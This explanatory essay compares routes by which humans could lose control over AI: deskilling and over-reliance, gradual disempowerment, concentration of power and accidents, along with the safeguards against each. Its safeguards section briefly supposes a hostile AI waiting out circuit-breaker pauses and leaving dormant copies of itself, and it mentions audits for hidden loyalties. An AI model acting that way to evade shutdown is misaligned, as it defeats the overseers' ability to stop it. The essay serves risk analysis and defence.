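A person can miss an error and still be able to do the work without help. Some of the early evidence on whether this ability lasts also comes from pilots. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with much of the automation switched off. Most still handled the controls well, even if they rarely practised, but many had trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position and recognising failed instruments. This decline in thinking skills matters for AI because AI mostly takes over thinking rather than manual work.

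The best-known recent study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the clinics introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen, and they then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648).

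The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points, or about 21% of its original level, not by 6.0% as Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) say in a letter to the journal under the same title. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

A before-and-after comparison can't establish that AI caused the rate to fall, because other things changed too. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the clinics used the free time to see more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, compared with 795 in the first. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the researchers couldn't adjust for this because they had no data on how long each inspection took. The two clinics with the highest initial rates also had the largest falls, as one would expect if luck had raised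 those initial rates. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

The results from days with AI are also puzzling, because the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, less than before the AI arrived. That difference could be due to chance, but it may also mean that something other than lost skill lowered the rate on all days, or that the doctors had become less attentive even when the AI was on. The average number of advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, hardly changed. In a reply printed with the letter from van de Sande and colleagues, the Polish researchers called their own work "hypothesis-generating". *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and doctors' reasoning, found no other direct evidence of deskilling.

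Pedersen, Mori and colleagues looked for the effect in Norway and didn't find it (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 2026). Thirteen doctors carried out 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it, and after they stopped using it. The table shows how often they found a polyp at least 5 millimetres wide.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
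|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group did significantly better or worse after using AI than before. But the trial can't rule out a moderate loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall of about five percentage points, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The less experienced doctors were also gaining practice throughout the trial, which could have hidden a loss.

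Both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may disappear once doctors stop using AI. That would be reassuring, because people who had to take over from AI would regain their skills by using them. But neither study can show what happens after 10 or 20 years of relying on AI.

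### People who never learn the work

The evidence is stronger for people who are still learning. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports randomised experiments with 1,222 people. In one, participants practised adding and multiplying fractions, and some had GPT-5 in a sidebar with the answers ready. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and set three more problems. Participants who had practised with AI solved 57% of these, compared with 74% for those who had practised alone.

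That gap probably overstates the effect. The researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three practice problems, and AI helped weak participants pass this test, so most of the people excluded came from the group without AI. In a second experiment, they tested everyone before the practice began, and the gap among the remaining 585 people shrank to six percentage points (71% against 77%). The effect is small, but it appeared after only about 15 minutes.

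Most people with AI said they had mainly used it to get answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, about as many as people who had practised alone. This comparison is weaker evidence because people chose how to use the AI. Participants also lost nothing by giving up, so some may have had the skill but not used it.

In a smaller experiment that was closer to real work, Shen and Tamkin had 52 software developers learn something new and randomly chose which of them could use AI. According to *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), the developers with AI scored 17% lower on a later test without it and didn't finish the task significantly faster. Those who had delegated the work to the AI scored lowest.

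Good work done with AI can also hide a lack of skill. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and Fu (2026) had people solve logic puzzles before, during and after a period with AI help. People who asked for help did worse once it was gone, and their results with AI made them look more capable than they were alone. An employer who sees only the finished work could therefore wrongly believe that a trainee is ready to take over.

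These experiments show that people learn less when AI does the work for them, but not that they lose skills they already have. An organisation can still lose the ability to do its work if its trainees learn too little before the experts retire. The harm depends on how people use AI, so schools and employers could prevent some of it. Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which practising maths with GPT-4 lowered pupils' later scores, but a version that acted more like a tutor did less harm.

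### Letting a chatbot decide

Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 gives some idea of how often people hand their judgement to AI in daily life, which experiments can't show. It found a moderate or severe risk of distorting users' beliefs, values or choices in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in about 5% of those about health or society. The rate was below 1% in software development, which accounted for about 40% of all conversations.

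In some of the most extreme cases, users called the AI "Master" and asked its permission for basic decisions. The researchers also looked for evidence of harm, such as users who regretted sending a message that Claude had written. They found signs of distorted actions in about one conversation in 5,600, and of users acting on distorted beliefs in about one in 2,100. The true rates are probably higher, because people who regret a decision may not go back and tell the chatbot.

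Such cases are serious for the people involved, but they show little about whether people could manage without AI. Someone who lets a chatbot write a difficult message may still be able to write one. Sharma and colleagues also don't regard every lost skill as disempowering, and give the example of navigating by the stars, which people with GPS don't need to do. But the US Naval Academy has resumed teaching it in case GPS is attacked, and the study doesn't measure the risk of needing a lost skill when the technology fails.

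### Better results with AI, weaker skills without it

AI can mislead people in some cases and still improve their work overall. A Swedish trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard breast cancer screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI estimated cancer risk and marked suspicious areas, and a second radiologist read only the mammograms with the highest risk. Gommers and colleagues (January 2026) reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* that screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard screening, without causing more false alarms.

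This is strong evidence that people and AI can do better together than people alone. But the trial compared screening methods, so it doesn't show what happened to the radiologists' own skills. Suppose that after ten years of using AI, they would find only 60% of cancers without it. Patients would still be better off on average unless the AI was unavailable about a third of the time ((80.5 − 73.8) / (80.5 − 60)), so a hospital that cares about average results would be right to keep using it.

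The skill radiologists retain without AI matters more for control. They need that skill to notice that the AI has begun to fail, and to keep screening going if they switch it off. They can be less skilled than the AI as long as they can prevent serious harm until someone repairs or replaces it.

Taking over also requires enough people. Interim results from the Swedish trial showed that AI reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%, as ecancer reported in January 2026. If a hospital cut its radiologists' reading hours by the same share, it would need about 79% more hours than it had left to go back to reading without AI (1 / 0.56 ≈ 1.79), even if every radiologist were as skilled as before.

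### The strike on a school in Minab

A strike that hit a school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed about 120 children may be a far more serious case of over-reliance. It happened during the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. In that war, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, Maven, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). That averages one target every 86 seconds, although many people work on targets at the same time.

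Press reports citing American officials blame the strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November. Maven reportedly used Claude at the time. In June, The Next Web reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

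Until the findings are public, nobody outside the investigation can tell whether this was automation bias. The answer depends on whether the software proposed the target, what the people who approved it could see, and how much time they had to check. Outdated intelligence can also mislead people who don't use AI. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after planners relied on old maps, even though an intelligence officer had questioned the target. AI could have made such a mistake more likely in Minab by producing targets faster than people could check them.

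If over-reliance did contribute, the strike shows how much harm people can do when they are formally in charge but don't check properly. It still wouldn't be evidence that they had lost the ability to stop, since commanders could have ordered fewer strikes or more checks the next day.

### Could a whole society take over again?

Individual errors can occur while society remains able to take back control from AI. Society would lose that ability only if the loss of skill lasted and affected nearly everyone who could step in, and if no older software, rival system or retired expert could fill the gap in time. The experiments on automation bias test none of these conditions, and the studies of deskilling cover small groups over short periods.

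*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why better evidence is hard to get. Controlled studies can measure whether people learn, but not across a whole society. Data from AI companies cover far more people, but they mostly show how people use the skills they already have, not whether the next generation is acquiring them. The paper acknowledges that current evidence doesn't prove AI is eroding learning on a large scale.

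People also check one another's work, but this helps only if they don't all make the same mistakes. If three reviewers each independently accept 80% of wrong answers, as people did in the experiment with trick questions, all three will accept about 51% of them (0.8³). If they all trust the AI for the same reason, all three could accept close to 80%.

Cyberattacks provide some evidence of how organisations cope when their technology suddenly stops. In May 2021, criminals locked the computers of Ireland's health service, and its hospitals went back to pen and paper. They cancelled many appointments but kept emergency care going. Restoring nearly all the systems took about four months. The hospitals coped because doctors and nurses still knew how to treat patients. They might have done much worse if the computers had also been making the diagnoses.

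Van de Sande and colleagues, like Bainbridge, recommend regular practice without the automation. They also want hospitals to measure doctors' performance with and without AI separately. A timed drill could test a whole organisation in the same way, so it wouldn't have to wait for an attack to find out whether its staff can take over.

Suppose the benefits agency has 60 regional offices. It could randomly choose 30 to decide some claims by hand every week, while the other 30 relied on AI as usual. Once a year, the agency would add wrong decisions to the AI's output and count how many staff noticed. It would then switch off the AI without warning and measure how long each office took to reach an acceptable speed and accuracy on urgent claims. To protect claimants, staff could work on copies of old claims while the AI continued to handle the real ones.

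If claimants can manage for five days without a payment, an office can safely switch off its AI if it recovers in two days, but not if it needs ten. The change from year to year would be even more informative. If recovery took longer every year only in the offices without practice, the danger would be real, but a few hours of manual work each week could prevent it. If it took longer in all 60 offices, practice wouldn't be enough, perhaps because the work had become too complicated for people to do by hand. If recovery still took two days everywhere after ten years, that would be good evidence against the fear of over-reliance, at least for this kind of work.

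Testing one office at a time would miss the danger that everyone loses the skill at the same time, because staff in the tested office could ask another office for help. The agency would also need to switch off the AI on the same day in every office and in any outside firm it would normally call on in an emergency.

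## Do people keep their power when their work is no longer needed?

Even if a drill showed that the benefits agency's caseworkers could take over from its AI, ministers might still have no reason to listen to them or to the claimants. Concerns about gradual disempowerment and the concentration of power both rest on the assumption that people have political influence because others need them.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments depend on people to work, pay taxes without being forced and carry out orders. Soldiers and police have relatives among the population, which limits how badly a government can treat people before its own forces refuse to act. Officials can soften a harsh law when they apply it.

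But being needed does not by itself give people power. Plantation owners in the American South depended on enslaved people, who had no rights because the owners could force them to work. In Qatar, foreigners do most of the work but have far fewer rights than citizens. People gain influence when they can withhold something a ruler wants and survive the consequences. How much influence they lose when they lose their jobs therefore depends on what other power they have.

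### Governments that live on oil

Oil-rich countries provide the closest thing to a test of the theory, because their governments can sell oil without much help from citizens. Political scientists call a country a "rentier state" if its government relies largely on this kind of income from abroad.

*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) used data from 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 to test whether a country's oil exports predicted how democratic it was five years later, on a scale from 0 to 10. After allowing for income, religion, earlier democracy scores and membership of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, relying on oil as heavily as Nigeria or Kuwait did in 1995 lowered a country's score by about 1.5 points.

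Exports of food and other crops, which employ many more people for the same income, didn't lower the score. This fits the idea that being needed matters. When Ross accounted for government revenue from personal and corporate taxes, the apparent effect of oil shrank by 17%, so taxation seems to explain part of the effect but not most of it. Oil-rich governments also spent more on their armies, which may have helped them resist demands for democracy.

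Oil producers may differ from other countries in ways that none of these measures capture. One remedy is to compare each country only with itself at other times, a method called fixed effects. Ross reported in a footnote that oil no longer had a significant effect when he did this. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo used the same method in 2011 with data going back to 1800, and concluded that there was no resource curse.

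Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed those data in *The Big Oil Change* and found that the answer depends on the period. Until the 1970s, a few foreign companies kept most of the profits from oil in developing countries. Governments then nationalised the industry or negotiated better contracts, and took the profits themselves. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without oil became democratic more than twice as often as countries with it. The difference remained when Andersen and Ross used fixed effects. They looked for a change over time after others had found no overall effect, which calls for some caution, but the timing fits the theory, because oil did little harm to democracy until the money went to the government.

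Governments also seem to become more responsive when their oil starts to run out. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) followed 36 countries from ten years before their oil production peaked to 20 years after. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them had become more democratic. After 15 years, their democracy scores had risen by an average of nine percentage points relative to the trend among oil producers, or 13 points for those that peaked after 1980. Government revenue fell and pro-democracy protests increased. The 36 countries remained much less democratic than countries without oil. A government that got its revenue from AI instead of oil might never face such a decline in revenue.

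In some places oil may even have helped democracy. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites research by Thad Dunning, who found that Latin America's oil-rich countries were more democratic on average than their neighbours. He argues that oil can pay for schools and pensions in place of higher taxes, so rich families have less to fear from voters. AI could have the same effect if it made governments rich enough to help the poor without taking much from anyone. But democracy later eroded in Venezuela, one of the article's examples, as Davidson noted.

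Comparisons between countries always leave some doubt because countries differ in so many ways. *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* (Weigel, 2020) reports an experiment within a single city, Kananga in the Democratic Republic of Congo. In 2016 the provincial government began sending collectors door to door to register owners and ask for property tax, in neighbourhoods chosen at random from a total of 356. The share of owners who paid rose from 0.1% to 11.6%. Residents also became about five percentage points more likely to attend a public meeting or submit an assessment of the government, an increase of 31%, although taking part cost the average person about a day's household income. Most comments at the meetings were demands for better services or a greater say in return for paying tax in future.

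This is good evidence that taxation leads people to demand more from a government, but it isn't evidence that the government gives them more, or that people who already have a say in government would stop making demands if they were no longer taxed.

### Soldiers, rebels and the vote

Governments have also needed people to fight for them. Ticchi and Vindigni (2008), in *War and Endogenous Democracy*, argue that a conscript army is effective only if its soldiers are willing to make an effort, which gives rulers a reason to offer them the vote.

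Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues (2018), in *The Martial Origins of Democracy*, found some support for this in data going back to the Napoleonic Wars. In countries where some men still couldn't vote, they counted 47 times when a government gave more men the vote. The yearly chance of this was about 1.5% without conscription, 2.3% with conscription in peacetime, and 11.9% with conscription in wartime. Over a four-year war, that comes to about 40% with conscription (1 − 0.881^4) and 6% without it.

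Ingesson and colleagues found no link between conscription and either votes for women or other democratic reforms. Rulers seem to have rewarded the people whose service they needed, and only when that service was dangerous. But Britain gave the vote to all men over 21 in 1918, and they kept it after conscription ended two years later. People can keep a right after the need that helped them win it has passed, although Britain still needed these men as workers.

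Rulers may also have given people the vote because they feared a revolution. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did The West Extend The Franchise?*, point out that a threatened elite could promise the poor money, but the poor would have little reason to believe this promise, because the elite could stop paying once the danger had passed. Giving the poor the vote makes the promise credible, since they can then enforce it.

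To test this explanation, Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, used revolutions abroad as a measure of how threatened European rulers felt between 1820 and 1938. Each additional revolutionary event elsewhere in Europe went along with an increase of about two percentage points in the share of men who could vote in neighbouring countries. In their model, an elite prefers extending the vote to repression if

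σ > (A − D) / (1 − β)

where σ is the cost of repression, A and D are the elite's yearly income under autocracy and democracy, and β is how much it values next year's income compared with this year's. Suppose democracy would cost the elite 2 units a year and β is 0.95. The right-hand side is then 2 / 0.05 = 40. If repression costs 50, the elite will extend the vote. If AI surveillance and robot police bring the cost down to 30, it will choose repression. An economy in which a few people own almost everything would also raise the right-hand side, because they would have more to lose from other people's votes.

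However, the model is about whether to grant the vote, and treats it as permanent once granted. Taking the vote away from people who have had it for a century could be much harder than never granting it.

Unemployed people can also fill the streets of a capital and start a revolution. They lose that power only if the government has forces that will act against them. In January 2011, Tunisia's army didn't save President Ben Ali from mass protests, and he fled. Two months later, the Bahraini monarchy crushed protests with the support of Saudi troops and a police force that had recruited heavily abroad. Robots would be even less likely than foreign police to side with a crowd, unless their designers had trained them to refuse orders to suppress protests.

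### Rights without leverage

Norway became a major oil producer in the 1970s and remained one of the world's most democratic countries. Its high average income may have protected its democracy. In Ross's model, an oil field that produces $10 billion a year lowers the democracy score of a country of 20 million people by 0.93 points if its average income is $800, but by only 0.16 points if it is $8,000. Norway's institutions were also well established by the 1970s, as all men had been able to vote since 1898 and all women since 1913.

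But Norway has always depended on its people's work. Most Norwegian adults work and pay taxes, and the state puts its oil income into a fund from which it aims to spend only about 3% a year. A government that ignored voters could still face strikes by teachers, nurses and offshore workers. Norway's experience is some evidence that good institutions can survive sudden wealth, but we can learn little from it about what would happen to them if people's work were no longer needed.

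Citizens of the Gulf monarchies are closer to that situation, because their governments need relatively little of their work. Many of them have free health care and well-paid public jobs but little say in how their country is run. These benefits last only as long as the rulers can afford them and want to keep providing them. Even these rulers need some of their citizens to run ministries and command troops.

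Pensioners in democracies have an income and real political power, although most have stopped working. Part of that power comes from workers, who support elderly parents, expect to retire themselves, and could strike if a government stopped paying pensions. Without a workforce, pensioners would lose these allies.

Groups that won rights with very little economic power are harder to reconcile with the theory. In April 1977, more than 100 disabled people occupied a federal building in San Francisco for nearly four weeks, until the American government signed rules against discrimination in programmes it funded. They couldn't have done much damage by refusing to work, and they succeeded largely because they convinced others that they were right. They also had help from people with more leverage, including a machinists' union that supported their delegation in Washington, and the officials they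 were pressing answered to an elected president.

Sympathy and a sense of justice can therefore give people some of the protection that strikes do, and automation wouldn't necessarily weaken those feelings. They have been less reliable when the people in power had a lot to gain from ignoring them, as the long history of slavery shows. We can't be sure from these cases what would happen if hardly anyone's work were needed, because no such society has ever existed.

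### Where workers stand now

Employee pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (December 2026). 2026 is on course to be the first year since records began in 1929 in which that share is below half.

The evidence on jobs is mixed. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, 2025) compared surveys of Danish workers with their employment records and found that chatbots had almost no effect on their pay or hours. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, 2025) used American payroll data and found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work. Older workers in the same occupations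 had mostly kept their jobs, and total employment was still growing. Both studies predate the much more capable AI agents of 2026.

A falling labour share is weak evidence that people are losing influence. Workers can earn more while their share declines. If the share drops from 52% to 49.6% while total income grows by 10%, total pay rises by about 5%. The share can also fall for reasons unrelated to AI, such as weak competition between companies, and it includes the pay of chief executives.

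Workers' leverage also depends more on how much disruption they can cause by stopping work than on their share of income. In October 2024, about 45,000 dockworkers closed ports along the American East and Gulf coasts for three days. They were only about one in 3,500 American workers, but they won a 62% pay rise over six years, and their final contract also restricted automation. If AI could have run the ports without them, the strike might have achieved nothing, even if their pay had been the same.

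Stronger evidence would show institutions responding less to people because they need them less. Researchers could follow the 50 American states, much as Andersen and colleagues followed oil producers, and record how much of each state's revenue depends on wages and how often its laws change in the direction most residents want. If the states where wage revenue fell fastest went from following majority opinion in 60 out of 100 disputes to 45, while the other states stayed at about 60, that would be a much clearer warning than a lower labour share. If both groups still followed majority opinion about equally often after wage revenue had collapsed in one of them, that would be strong evidence against the theory.

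### If AI can do nearly all work

Automation can raise wages for years before it makes them collapse. As long as some tasks need a person, machines that do the other tasks can make that person's work more valuable. An architect whose software does all the drawings can design more houses. But as fewer tasks remain, more people compete to do them. Kulveit and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified model, inspired by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages grow at first, then collapse before automation is complete. Rising wages in the next few years therefore wouldn't prove that wages will hold up later.

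Once AI can do every task, its cost limits what anyone will pay a person. If AI can do an hour of an accountant's work for $3, few employers will pay an accountant more than $3 an hour. Pascual Restrepo concludes in *We Won't Be Missed* (2025) that wages in such an economy would settle at the cost of the computing power needed to replace the worker. Labour's share of total income would approach zero. Wages might not be low, though, because computing power could remain expensive if companies had many other profitable uses for it.

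This outcome depends on AI being able to do practically everything that matters. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones showed in 2017 that labour can keep a large share of income if even a few essential tasks are hard to automate, because spending shifts towards whatever is still scarce. People may also keep paying human priests, nannies and footballers because they prefer humans in those roles. Such jobs could provide a good income but would give people much less political leverage than they have now, because a government can survive a strike by footballers far more easily than one by power station workers.

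### Living on shares or on the state

If wages disappear, income will go to whoever owns the machines and the land. The owners could still elect directors and sell their shares even if AI made all the daily decisions. They would also have the motive and the money to defend their property rights, so Davidson has a strong objection to the claim that all humans would lose control.

It offers much less to people who own very little. According to the Federal Reserve, the poorer half of American households own only about 1% of the shares that households hold. Suppose a country has an income of 100, and the poorer half of its people earn 20 of that in wages. AI then takes over all the work and raises the country's income to 1,000, all of which goes to shareholders. With 1% of the shares, the poorer half would receive 10, half of what they earned before. They would also have almost no votes at company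 meetings.

Redistribution could easily make up the lost income. A tax of 1% on all income, paid out to the poorer half, would bring them back to about 20. They might need more if AI companies had driven up the price of land and energy, but the country could afford it. But they would depend on someone else's decision to pay them. Kulveit and colleagues point out that this reverses the old relationship, in which the state depended on its citizens for money.

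Alaska's experience shows how insecure such payments can be. The state has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut it by about half, to $1,022, because the state was short of money, and Alaska's supreme court ruled the following year that residents had no automatic right to the full amount. Voters then elected a governor who promised to restore it, but the legislature has usually paid less than the old formula would require. Most Alaskans had other income, but a similar cut would be a disaster for people who lived entirely on the dividend, and even the possibility of one would make them reluctant to offend whoever set the amount.

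Acemoglu and Robinson's argument applies here too, because people can rely on a promise of future payments only as far as they have the power to enforce it. Votes would give them that power as long as the losers of an election had to accept the result. That requires election officials who count honestly, judges who are willing to rule against the government, and soldiers who won't help it stay in office illegally. A country could automate nearly all its factories and offices and still have people in those jobs. Automating the army and the courts could therefore be more dangerous for voters than automating the rest of the economy, especially if it made an AI-enabled coup possible.

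Governments could also give everyone shares, so that people don't have to rely on a yearly decision. Russia tried something similar in 1992, when it gave its citizens vouchers they could exchange for shares in state companies. Many people sold theirs cheaply because they needed cash, and within a few years a small group of businessmen controlled much of the country's industry. A public fund whose shares nobody can sell would avoid this, but people would then need a way to control its managers. Those who own little have a better chance of winning such rights while employers and governments still need their work.

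## Are these separate risks? Likelihoods and safeguards compared

How urgently people need to secure such rights depends on how likely they are to lose control, but nobody has a good estimate. Expert opinion "varies greatly", according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Some experts consider a loss of control implausible, while others think it could end in human extinction. They disagree about what AI will be able to do, how it will behave and where people will use it. This finding comes from a chapter about AI that works against oversight, so it helps little in judging the danger from obedient AI.

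### What the surveys asked

For the largest survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. In October 2023, they asked some participants how likely it was that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16%. Other participants were asked about the same outcome resulting specifically from "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", and their median answer was 10%. An outcome can't be more likely from one cause than from all causes combined, so the doubled median must come from either the wording or chance differences between the groups.

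Neither question separates obedient AI from misaligned AI. Another question in the survey, about how much concern various scenarios deserved over the next 30 years, came closer. For authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations, 73% of respondents chose "substantial" or "extreme" concern. These answers don't measure probability, since a person can reasonably worry a lot about a 2% chance of tyranny.

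In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records of prediction, to estimate an even narrower risk, that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median estimate was 3% among the experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters. These figures do not cover permanent rule by a small group, because the rest of humanity would still be alive.

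A few estimates distinguish between kinds of catastrophe. Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett published a survey of 75 AI safety and governance researchers in 2021. They asked how likely several scenarios would be if AI had caused an existential catastrophe, including takeover by a superintelligence, Christiano's slow-rolling catastrophe, war and misuse. The researchers disagreed widely, and no scenario was a clear favourite. Christiano gave his own best guesses in April 2023. He put the chance that humanity would irreversibly ruin its future within ten years of building powerful AI at 46%. Of this, 22 percentage points came from AI takeover, 9 from other causes of extinction, and 15 from other mistakes, such as a permanent dystopia or unwise commitments. Although he expects loyal AI to solve many problems, he placed about half the danger outside AI takeover, and not all of that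 half involves obedient AI.

All of these figures are at least three years old and predate the AI agents of 2026. Almost no estimates exist for the individual routes. Stix and colleagues decline to estimate the likelihood of any scenario. 80,000 Hours is "very uncertain" about gradual disempowerment, partly because it is hard to separate from the risk of power-seeking AI. It also notes that some versions could look like a utopia, with people living happily under benevolent AI, so disempowerment may be more likely than disaster.

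### Why nobody can add the figures up

People who estimate the chance of "loss of control" may not be estimating the same thing. A US bill introduced by Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, quoted by Stix and colleagues, includes any case in which an AI system "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming". Read literally, this definition covers things that happen every day. On Apollo's own scale, strict loss of control means an outcome as bad as extinction. Neither definition covers a minister who uses obedient AI to cut off a hostile region.

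The routes also overlap. Suppose most people permanently lose control in ten of 100 possible futures. In six of those ten, a faulty update cripples a country's payments, nobody can do the work by hand, and the president takes emergency powers and never gives them up. All six are accidents if we classify them by what triggered them, cases of over-reliance if we classify them by why the country couldn't recover, and seizures of power if we classify them by who ended up in charge. Adding the three counts gives 18, although only six futures are involved.

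Neither ranking the routes nor adding up their risks makes sense. The country could have escaped all six disasters by any one of three measures, which were preventing the accident, keeping staff who could process payments, and limiting the president's emergency powers. Even if the routes were easy to tell apart, three risks of 10% each would not have a fixed total. The chance of at least one occurring could be anywhere from 10%, if they always occurred together, to 30%, if no two ever did. It is more useful to compare how much danger each safeguard would remove and what it would cost.

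### Which safeguards would alignment research supply anyway?

A government can decide whether a risk needs separate treatment without knowing how likely it is. If work on misalignment would produce every safeguard the risk calls for, treating the risk separately has no practical benefit. The table lists early warning signs for each route to losing control and the main measures against it.

| Route | Early signs | Safeguards |
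|---|---|---|
| Accidents | More near misses; staff who override or switch off automatic limits | Limits on what AI can reach and do; automatic pauses |
| Over-reliance | Slower recovery in drills; fewer planted errors caught | Regular manual work; enough trained staff to run a basic service |
| Gradual disempowerment | Laws and budgets that follow public opinion less as revenue from wages falls | Votes, ownership and posts that people keep even if nobody needs their work |
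| Concentration of power | A widening gap between the AI a few insiders use and what everyone else can get | Shared access; audits for hidden loyalties; rules on lawful use |

Of the three risks, accidents are the hardest to justify treating separately. Stix and colleagues recommend giving AI only the access it needs, which would restrain a scheming system as well as a faulty one, so people who worry about misalignment already want it.

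Automatic pauses, or circuit breakers, are more specific to accidents, because a hostile system could wait for a pause to end. It might also have left dormant copies of itself elsewhere, so people would have to eliminate the system before lifting any restrictions, according to *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*. The paper argues that institutions could install circuit breakers now with little political difficulty, whereas the more drastic plans for hostile AI would need approval at the national security level.

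Most of the evidence on whether circuit breakers work comes from markets, and it is mixed. In January 2016 China's stock exchanges introduced one that stopped trading for 15 minutes if prices fell by 5%, and for the rest of the day if they fell by 7%. It closed the market on 4 January, its first trading day, and again three days later, within half an hour of the opening. Regulators suspended it that evening. Traders had apparently rushed to sell before the breaker stopped trading. AI agents that had learned where the limit was might do the same, though a simple program wouldn't.

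*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, concludes that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents and that developers need stronger incentives to use them. It also sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, including giving them minimal access and being able to interrupt them. The evidence for these principles varies a lot, and is less developed for systems of many interacting agents, where Perrow's theory would predict the worst unexpected failures.

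Over-reliance needs its own safeguards because alignment research won't train staff to work without AI. If researchers made AI perfectly loyal, caseworkers would be just as out of practice, and they would have even less reason to check its decisions. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* points out that officials are more likely to order a shutdown if they know the harm will be manageable, so having staff ready to take over the work would also help against misaligned AI.

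Some evidence suggests that planting errors keeps checkers alert. In an experiment published in *Nature* in 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers look for tools in pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. In a follow-up two years later, volunteers missed fewer tools when the experiment included short bursts of pictures in which tools were common, with feedback on each answer. A benefits agency could likewise plant false decisions among those its reviewers check, though attentive reviewers might still be unable to take over from its AI.

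Because *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* classes gradual disempowerment as a kind of accident, it recommends circuit breakers for that too. They seem a poor fit, because a slow loss of influence has no sudden spike for a breaker to detect, and another off switch is useless to a society too dependent on AI to use the ones it has. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that overlapping layers of defence may also be less effective against risks that arise from society as a whole than against accidents or misuse.

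80,000 Hours lists measures that Kulveit and colleagues suggest, including progressive taxes on AI revenue, legal requirements for human oversight, and AI delegates that would represent people's interests while staying competitive. Of these three, only the delegates would depend on alignment research, since a disloyal delegate would be worse than none.

Reserving positions for people may achieve little by itself. German law gives employees half the seats on the supervisory boards of the largest companies, but shareholders choose the chair, who can break a tie. Simon Jäger, Shakked Noy and Benjamin Schoefer reviewed the research on such arrangements in 2022 and found small effects at most, possibly because the arrangements give workers little real authority. If ministries had to keep a few human officials, those officials would also need the power to block decisions.

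Safeguards against misaligned AI only partly protect against concentration of power. Auditors who look for hidden loyalties use much the same methods as researchers who look for misaligned goals, so progress on one helps with the other. But no alignment technique can determine who should command an army. Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and let no single person direct enough of it to stage a coup. Research on human armies offers some support for this. Erica De Bruin found in 2018 that coups were more likely to fail against rulers who had divided their forces. However, those rulers didn't face fewer attempts, and creating a new force made an attempt more likely the following year.

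### When one safeguard weakens another

A government worried about accidents and races might put all advanced AI development under one closely supervised project, while one worried about coups would want several projects, so that no one had sole use of the best AI. As a simple model, suppose each project has a 1% chance of a catastrophic accident, and each project's leader has a 5% chance of trying to seize power. Suppose also that an attempt succeeds only if more than half of the leaders take part, and that the accidents and the leaders' decisions are all independent.

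| Projects | Catastrophic accident | Successful seizure of power | At least one of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 5.0% | 6.0% |
| 3 | 3.0% | 0.7% | 3.7% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 0.1% | 5.0% |
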